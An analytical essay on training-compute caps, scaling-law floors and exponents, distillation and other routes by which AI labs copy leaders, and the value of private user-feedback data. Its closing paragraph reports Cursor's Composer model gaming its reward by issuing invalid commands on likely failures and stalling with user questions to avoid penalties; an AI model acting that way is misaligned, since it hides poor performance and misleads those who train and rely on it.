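The first limit, the unpredictability of text itself, has an exact form. If p is the true distribution of text and m is the model's, the expected loss is

loss = H(p) + KL(p, m)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. KL(p, m) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. A model's expected loss is the sum of the two, so it can't be lower than H(p). This theorem doesn't give the value of H(p) for English prose or Python code.

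A model also has to learn the distribution from a finite sample. A trillion tokens contain limited evidence about an obscure language, and no amount of computation can recover what the sample leaves undetermined. Theorems about this limit apply to idealized learning problems, so researchers estimate it for real text by fitting curves.

Even when the data contain the information, extracting it takes computation. In an extreme case, encryption, a known text looks random once encrypted. Anyone with the key can predict every character, but finding the key by trial could take longer than the age of the universe. Ordinary text probably contains milder versions of this problem, such as a hard puzzle followed by its answer. A per-run cap restricts this kind of computation, but no theorem establishes how many operations a developer needs to reach a given loss on natural text, so any figure for the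 most efficient possible method is a guess.

### The Chinchilla formula and its floor

The team behind the Chinchilla model, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with one term for each source of loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Several of these letters had other meanings earlier. Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five are fitted constants. A is therefore not algorithmic efficiency, and β is unrelated to ideas getting harder to find. E represents the unpredictability of text, A/N^α the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the loss from training it for a limited time on limited data.

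The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a run at a cap of 10^25 FLOP, with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

| Term | Loss | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | A theorem that some floor exists; a fit for its value |
| A/N^α | 0.07 | A fitted curve |
| B/D^β | 0.08 | A fitted curve |
| Total | 1.85 | |

If these numbers were exact, perfect methods could lower the loss of such a run by only 0.16. But E is the value that the fitted curve approaches as models and datasets become infinitely large, and the main set of fixed-budget runs used only between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

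Quite different floors can fit the same range. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version that depends only on compute:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

A curve with a floor of 1.5, an exponent of 0.125 and a suitable constant stays within about 0.01 of the original curve throughout the range of those runs. At 10^25 FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.14 on the original curve and 0.25 on the alternative.

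The original fit also had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the reported formula did not fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the published constants. Uncertainty as small as the paper reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the original team had probably run fewer than 500. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula describes the full dataset well, but that when fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions got worse for runs with 50 times the compute.

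The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to C4, a collection of web pages, that implies a floor of about 1.87. On OpenAI's own code, even GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, far below Chinchilla's estimated minimum. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because code is more predictable than prose and OpenAI and DeepMind split text into tokens differently. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, report that Pachocki lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties with using loss as a limit.

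### What theory says about the exponents

The floor limits how low the loss can go, but not how efficient training can become. Under the fitted formula, every doubling of efficiency removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. The size of that fraction depends on the formula's exponents, which some theorists think come from the structure of the data.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Yasaman Bahri and co-authors treat data as points on a d-dimensional surface. A network predicts the answer at a new point from the training points around it. With D training points, the typical distance between neighbors shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. For common kinds of networks, they derive a data exponent (the power at which error falls as data grows) of at least about 4/d. If it equals 4/d, an exponent of 0.28 would match a surface with about 14 dimensions.

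Li and Maddison describe a related theory based on linear regression. In this theory, the strength of the i-th strongest pattern in the data is proportional to i^(−q), and failing to learn that pattern adds an error proportional to i^(−p). A model with N parameters can learn only the first N patterns, which leaves an error proportional to N^(−(p−1)). The model learns stronger patterns first, and after D examples the remaining error is proportional to D^(−(p−1)/q). Chinchilla's exponents would follow if p were 1.34 and q about 1.2.

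Mathematicians can prove these results for the simplified models, but they apply to language models only by analogy. The data can't fully explain the exponent, since Transformers had a larger one than LSTMs when researchers trained both on the same text. A better method can evidently use structure in the text that an older one misses.

Learning theory also provides minimax lower bounds, which give the smallest error that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem in a defined class. Hoffmann and colleagues compare their data term with one such bound from optimization theory, under which the error falls no faster than D^(−0.5). Their fitted exponent of 0.28 is well below 0.5, and they urge developers to raise it. Ten times the data would cut the data term by 68% with an exponent of 0.5, compared with 48% at the fitted value.

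Developers need to exploit some special structure in text to beat a minimax bound, but the bound doesn't show that text is as hard to learn as the worst problem in the class, or that 0.5 is the limit for language. Most such bounds also count examples, not operations, so they are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve under a cap on compute.

### The human lifetime as a comparison

People learn a great deal with what may be a modest amount of computation:

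10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

A billion seconds is about 32 years. On this estimate, an adult's entire learning would fit ten times into a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

The figure of 10^15 operations a second is very uncertain. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells, and each carries perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, or 10^22 to 10^26 over 32 years. The true value could be outside this range, because nobody knows how much of the detail in a synapse matters.

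If a developer needed 10^27 FLOP to train a model that could match a skilled professional at everything, the central estimate would suggest that methods could become at least 1,000 times as efficient, with a range of 10 to 100,000 times.

The brain doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped its layout and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years, and counting that work would add enormously to the total. But most of it would correspond to research, which a per-run cap doesn't count. The human genome also holds only about six billion bits, far too few to specify the strengths of 10^14 synapses, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning. Evolution's long search still shows that an efficient method may be extremely hard to find, and its success doesn't mean that a few thousand researchers will repeat it in a decade.

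People and language models also learn different things. A large model learns more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any person could, so matching a human may be too low a standard for 10^24 operations. But a person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by the age of 30, tens of thousands of times fewer than the 17 trillion tokens in the example above. People make up for some of this through sight, touch and trying things themselves. The brain is not an upper limit on efficiency, since it has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts.

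### Estimates of the remaining room

Published estimates rest largely on comparisons like this one. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI can do all AI research. The range is wide because it combines guesses about the brain with guesses about how far a designer could improve on it.

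If efficiency triples each year, a 1,000-fold improvement would take a little over six years and a millionfold improvement nearly 13. Unless progress speeds up a lot, a limit on efficiency gains that far away would have little effect on competition in the first few years of a cap.

There are more direct signs that current methods waste compute. Magic's fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows that at least one leading open recipe was far from the limit of efficiency. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

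Reinforcement learning looks especially wasteful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that an hour of it gives a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much to learn from as an hour of pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single grade, and a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. Richer feedback could save a great deal of compute, although some tasks may not provide it.

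### What an efficiency gap is worth

If a developer always chooses the best combination of model size and data, Chinchilla's two exponents combine into a single exponent for compute:

αβ/(α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

A developer at the cap whose methods are 3.5 times as efficient as a rival's has a reducible loss about 17% lower, because 3.5^(−0.15) is about 0.83. The table uses the long-run efficiency ratios from the example of two developers who share nothing, plus a ratio of 100, and assumes the follower's reducible loss is 0.16.

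| Leader's efficiency advantage | Reduction in reducible loss | Difference in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9% | 0.014 |
| 3.5 | 17% | 0.027 |
| 12 | 31% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.08 |

The exponent matters more here than the floor. An older scaling law, from 2020, had a compute exponent of 0.057, which would shrink the 17% to 7%. With the alternative floor of 1.5, the 3.5-fold advantage would be worth about 0.036 instead of 0.027.

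One way to interpret such a gap is by how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error would need an expected number of tokens of about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For a difference of 0.027, that is about 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. A human reader would probably need far more.

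### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on small budgets will eventually perform about as well as the best ones, because each further reduction in loss takes so much more compute. They compare a rich developer, whose training spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Each year, both get 1.4 times as many operations per dollar from better chips and a 2.8-fold gain from better methods. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the rich one.

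With their formula, the difference in loss between the rich and meek developers peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 by year ten. By then the rich developer is spending about 340,000 times as much but has almost no reducible loss left, while the meek developer is still making progress.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best overall scores on a difficult knowledge test with the best scores among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap had narrowed considerably. When they instead grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

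Under a per-run cap, some of these assumptions no longer apply. Developers can't gain an advantage by outspending others on final runs, and cheaper chips help a poor developer afford a full run but don't raise the limit on operations. Returns in loss still diminish, but the assumption that everyone's methods improve equally may not hold.

The gap in loss can close even without that assumption. The algebra is the same whether the leader's extra growth in effective compute comes from money or from better methods. Suppose two developers start level at the cap, and each year the follower's efficiency triples while the leader's grows eightfold. The gap in loss peaks at just under 0.04 after a little over four years, when the leader is about 70 times as efficient as the follower. The gap then shrinks, even though the leader's efficiency advantage keeps growing.

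*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose team includes the first paper's three authors, acknowledges that companies may keep their improvements secret. It argues that secrecy would delay convergence but not prevent it in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. It also warns that the gap can grow for a long time before it starts to close.

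### When a small difference in loss matters

Models can converge in loss and still differ in what they can do. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of elementary arithmetic. Only a small share of tokens depends on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules to predict those tokens well. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic cuts the loss on those tokens from 2 to nearly 0. A model that can add would then have an average loss only about 0.0002 lower than an otherwise identical model that can't.

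OpenAI's results suggest that this happens in practice. A model with a loss of about 0.76 on the company's code, compared with GPT-4's 0.91, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news. Post-training also improved between the two models, so pretraining can't explain the whole difference. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Raschka is struck by how well loss still tracks the performance users perceive, even though it doesn't measure success at tasks. But it is hard to predict which capabilities will appear at a particular loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

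Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap between two developers closes can depend on how it is measured. If both developers' effective compute (C) keeps growing, their scores must eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure with no maximum, their scores converge only if they grow more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. The paper illustrates the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so she will eventually notice little difference between the best model and a cheaper one. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish, so he will keep benefiting from the best model.

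To see how this second measure works, suppose a task consists of n steps, and the model has a chance ε of failing at each one. The longest task it can finish with probability q is about

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

If the failure rate ε falls in proportion to the reducible loss, a developer with a 3.5-fold efficiency advantage will have a model with a 17% lower failure rate that can finish tasks about 21% longer. The 21% lead stays constant as long as the efficiency advantage remains 3.5-fold, so the gap in hours grows as both developers' models improve. When the follower's model can finish a 10-hour task, the leader's can finish a 12-hour task, and when the follower's reaches 1,000 hours, the leader's reaches about 1,200.

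The real advantage may be larger than the formula predicts. METR found that the length of the tasks AI models could finish doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, the formula would predict a doubling only about every 21 months. If effective compute explained all of the observed growth, a 3.5-fold advantage in it would mean tasks about 75% longer. Some of the growth probably came from post-training and from letting models work longer on each task, so the best estimate is likely between the formula's 21% and 75%.

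If efficiency has a ceiling, even these gaps must close once the follower reaches it, because effective compute can't grow past that point. Until then, some customers may care only about which model is best. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the top performer. A developer that stayed slightly ahead could keep winning such contracts even as its measured lead shrank toward zero.

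## How followers obtain the leaders' methods

A follower that copies a leader lags by at most the time it takes to learn of the leader's idea and use it in a new model. That time depends heavily on how the idea reaches the follower, and a leader can slow some routes much more easily than others.

### Papers, released models and people

Labs can learn a method from a published paper, sometimes in enough detail to test it the same week. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, concluded that frontier methods had come to spread mainly through employees who change companies. A leader that stops publishing can still read what others publish. Epoch AI points out that the largest labs follow the academic literature and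 can also copy smaller rivals, especially those that release their models.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so followers get the capability itself. The files also show the network's design, and many developers publish a technical report about the training. They rarely release the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This is a large omission if better data has contributed more to algorithmic progress than better model design, as it did in Patel and Han's small runs.

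A lab that builds directly on another lab's weights doesn't need the recipe used to train them. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays one explanation of how Chinese labs keep up, which is that DeepSeek releases a base model near the frontier and the others close the remaining gap through post-training. A cap on the total compute in any one model would restrict this, because a lab building on DeepSeek's model would have to count the compute DeepSeek had already used, and could do no further training if DeepSeek had reached the cap.

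A researcher who changes employers can bring a working training recipe and knowledge of what failed, which papers seldom report. The new employer still has to train a model, which takes about three months in Epoch AI's example, while the leader keeps improving. Leaders can slow this transfer by paying researchers more or by showing each one only part of the recipe, though restricting access also slows their own work.

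It is unclear whether job moves favor followers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. Some researchers leave leading labs for smaller ones such as France's Mistral, but the leaders also hire from smaller labs and universities.

### What a finished product reveals

Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that something is possible. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, but several labs had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

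These are cases where copying worked, and outsiders may not know about a method that nobody has managed to copy. Some methods are also much easier to infer than others. If a model reasons at length before answering, that is a strong hint about how it was trained, but a better optimizer or pretraining data filter leaves hardly any trace in the answers.

A leader can make its models harder to distill by showing users less of their output. Google stopped displaying its Gemini models' full reasoning to users, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A leader can also delay releasing a model, but it forgoes the revenue in the meantime.

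### How distillation works

To distill a leader's model, a follower collects tasks in an area where it wants to improve, such as programming problems, and sends them to that model. It checks the answers, for instance by running the code or using another model to grade it, and discards the bad ones. Then it trains its own model to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. They first translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages.

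In the original form of the technique, from 2015, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the next token:

loss = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal q. The follower sees only the token y that the teacher wrote, so it minimizes −ln p(y), the ordinary pretraining loss applied to the teacher's text, and learns less from each token than it would with q.

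After that, the student usually needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which the teacher's answers can't replace. Distillation also leaves the follower's methods unchanged. To match the leader's next model, the follower needs new answers from that model or better methods of its own. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

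Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill. The gains shrink if the student model is too small. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

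Collecting the data takes little time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic now looks for suspicious patterns of use, shares what it finds with other companies, and is developing ways to make its outputs less useful for training. But new accounts replace the ones it bans, and a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

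### Whether a cap would count the teacher

A follower's distilled model benefits from the compute that went into the teacher, so a cap could in principle count some of that compute toward the student's total. Suppose the student is trained on 100 billion tokens, roughly what Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained from Claude, and both models use 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student on it takes about 6 × 10^22. The total is less than 1% of a 10^25 FLOP cap, so counting the generation of the data would hardly restrict distillation.

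Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's cap would drastically restrict distillation. If the teacher had used the full 10^25 FLOP, its students would have no compute left for their own training. The rule would also stop leaders from distilling their large models into small, cheap ones, which they do routinely. Inspectors would have to work out which model wrote each piece of training text, even though the web is already full of unlabeled AI output. Exempting the teacher's training, as the European Commission's guidelines do, is easier to enforce.

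The exemption would let followers benefit from compute that someone else paid for, but it would also help leaders. Leaders can see their own models' full output probabilities and can learn from models they never released. They may also have teacher models trained before the cap. Epoch AI speculatively estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI could close outside access to such a model and still use it to teach new ones.

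### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

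China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry said that many US companies distilled Chinese models. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

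Chen and Li object that the agencies provided no evidence. Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

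The larger disagreement is over how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects describes the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek as too few to matter much. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully, but says distillation was probably not crucial.

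*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger case against the official US view. The author argues that Chinese labs use distilled answers mostly as starting material for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterward. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 successfully without such examples, though less efficiently. Without American models, Chinese labs could pay human experts to write examples, as American labs do. Zyphra also distills other companies' models, so the author has a stake in the question, as do Anthropic and both governments.

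The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. If distillation is worth a factor of three to five in compute, it makes up about half to 70% of a tenfold compute disadvantage on a logarithmic scale. It could then be the largest single reason the gap is narrow, and Chinese engineers' own work could still account for a large part.

A distilled model doesn't always perform worse than the model it was distilled from. An April 2026 White House memorandum described models made by unauthorized distillation as falling short of the originals' full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this recently stopped being consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

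### The delay between closed and open models

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones on the most recent measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since proprietary models first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI uses a more elaborate method and found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculates its capability index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This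 standard is generous to open models, and the delay rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher.

Other tests mostly show longer delays. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model in mid-2026 was four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a delay of six to seven months in October on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. These figures all exclude the leading companies' unreleased models.

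### Why the delay could change under a cap

Followers' delay today reflects differences in budget as well as in method. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. By Epoch AI's estimates, training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much as GPT-5. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would not have affected Moonshot's training run but would have cut OpenAI's by a factor of more than six.

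The budget difference can be converted into time. At the overall catch-up rate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), 20-fold a year, an elevenfold difference in compute takes

ln 11 / ln 20 ≈ 0.8 years

to overcome, or almost ten months. That is longer than the whole measured delay, so equal budgets would seem to put Moonshot ahead. That conclusion is too strong. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, Moonshot may have tuned its model to the tests, and some of its apparent efficiency may have come from distilling American models. But equal budgets would probably help followers considerably.

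Other effects of a cap would slow followers down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. With slower progress, followers would also take longer to close any remaining efficiency gap. The present delay of three or four months is therefore a poor predictor of the delay under a cap.

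### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets reach each new capability first.

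In their model, a developer that invests i dollars can buy b operations and gets performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

The function f_h represents the price of computing and f_a the efficiency of the algorithms. Both improve over time, and at first Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has the same f_a. A cap changes only the first equation:

b = min(f_h(i), cap)

Under a cap on training compute, a developer that can pay for a full-sized run can't buy more training with extra money. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and a new capability needs 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a method that makes every developer ten times as efficient would let any of them reach that capability with a full-sized run.

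| Compute a developer can afford | Effective compute without a cap, before and after | Effective compute with the cap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^26, then 10^27 | 10^25, then 10^26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^25, then 10^26 | 10^25, then 10^26 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^24, then 10^25 | 10^24, then 10^25 |

Without the cap, the richest developer has the capability from the start, and the middle one gets it only when the method improves. With the cap, both get it at the same time. Better methods still improve the richest developer's models, but its larger budget no longer puts it ahead of other developers who can afford a training run at the cap.

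The access effect continues. A run of 10^25 FLOP now costs about $22 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, as it roughly has for AI chips, the same run will cost about $700,000 in ten years, and even the poorest developer in the table could afford a run at the cap.

The performance effect still favors the leader if its f_a is better than everyone else's. Pilz and colleagues allow for this when they relax their assumptions, because large companies can hire more top researchers and keep their findings private. Without a cap, such secrets add to the advantage of a larger run. Under a binding cap, developers training at the cap can differ only in their methods and data, so the leader reaches new capabilities first only while its rivals lack its knowledge.

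### Secrecy and theft

A cap would therefore give leaders a stronger reason to keep secrets, because a company whose methods leaked could no longer stay ahead with a bigger training run. If the leader triples its efficiency every year, its advantage over a rival that copies everything after four months is at most 1.4-fold. The maximum rises to threefold if the leader keeps its methods secret for a year, and to ninefold if it keeps them secret for two.

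Rivals would also have a stronger reason to obtain those secrets. A wealthy follower that can't spend its money on a larger training run might use it to hire the leader's researchers. Theft would also become more rewarding. A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capability at once and can distill it using the full output probabilities, but doesn't learn how to make the next model. Stolen code and research notes explain how. They are also harder to protect, because the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about a terabyte, while the description of a new optimizer fits in a short message.

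Parrack says the American lead is functionally illusory if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and algorithms. He adds that the leading labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help to do so.

Labs can still differ greatly in their methods. Magic's methods were far more efficient than DeepSeek's, even though both companies could read the same papers and download the same open models. Leaders probably can't hide for long that a new kind of model works, but they may be able to hide for much longer how they select data and combine many small improvements.

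## Private data and user feedback

A lab can keep its data to itself more easily than its ideas. A researcher who joins a rival can explain how the old employer built a dataset, but the rival still has to build or buy one. Incumbents also have many users, whose reactions to a model can serve as training data. The advantage this gives them under a fixed training budget depends on how much the data improves a model and whether other labs can find a substitute.

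### Why better data works like extra compute

A cap limits the product of parameters and tokens, since C ≈ 6 × P × D. Suppose that only a share u of the tokens teaches the model anything. The developer uses compute on all D tokens, but the model learns from only u × D of them:

P × (u × D) = u × C / 6

The resulting model is the same as one from a run of size u × C in which every token was useful. A developer that raises u from one-half to one therefore doubles its algorithmic efficiency, because it gets a model that would otherwise have taken twice the compute. This assumes that useless tokens do no harm and that there is enough useful text to fill the run.

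Poor data wastes compute in reinforcement learning too. If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each, cost $480, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task five times. Mechanize sells reinforcement learning tasks, so it benefits if labs decide that cheap ones waste money, but its basic point holds.

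### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han paired yearly model recipes with yearly public datasets to measure how much progress came from data and how much from models. Each recipe specified the network design, optimizer and training settings. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), an open model from the research institute Ai2. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. For the 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, the developers started with a far larger scrape of the web and used a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

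They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best split between model size and data at each budget. Every model used the same tokenizer. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the training text differed, so they used scores on the ten tests, which are mostly multiple choice. They calculated the gain from a newer dataset by dividing the compute needed to reach a given score with the old data by the compute needed with the new data.

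| Improvement | Gain from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both, measured together | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair gives a gain of about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. The lower figure is the better estimate of combined progress. Patel and Han consider the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 pairs. The difference between 15 and 44 suggests that the improvements overlap more than Patel and Han conclude.

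Newer data wasn't always better. The Pile, which combines 22 sources such as medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that little of this material helps with test questions written in ordinary web English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a test of law or programming.

They also give several reasons data might matter less in large runs. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Labs make this problem worse by training models for up to 100 times longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get smaller models that are cheaper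 to run. Meanwhile, much of the benefit of better model design doesn't appear in small runs, because its main contribution was to keep very large runs stable and within memory limits.

The 12-fold figure may therefore not apply to runs near a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It also doesn't measure the value of private data, because all seven datasets were public, and most were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl. A lab with a better secret filter could gain an advantage even from public text, but selection can improve a fixed archive only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, developers need new data, such as expert-written or synthetic examples, which Patel and Han did not test.

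### What users teach a model

Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, trains its Composer models on the reactions of its own users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The editor records what users do after Composer responds, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

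When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the improved model did modestly better. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor had earlier used the technique on Tab, its autocomplete model, and reports that the new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

A follower can't simply buy this kind of feedback, because it works best when it concerns the current model's own behavior. Cursor releases updates quickly partly for this reason. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. But a rival with a tenth of Cursor's traffic could collect a batch of the same size in about two days, so it could still improve its model, though less often.

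Learning from users also takes skilled staff, because models learn to exploit flaws in how they are rewarded. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. At another point, it began putting off risky edits by asking users questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

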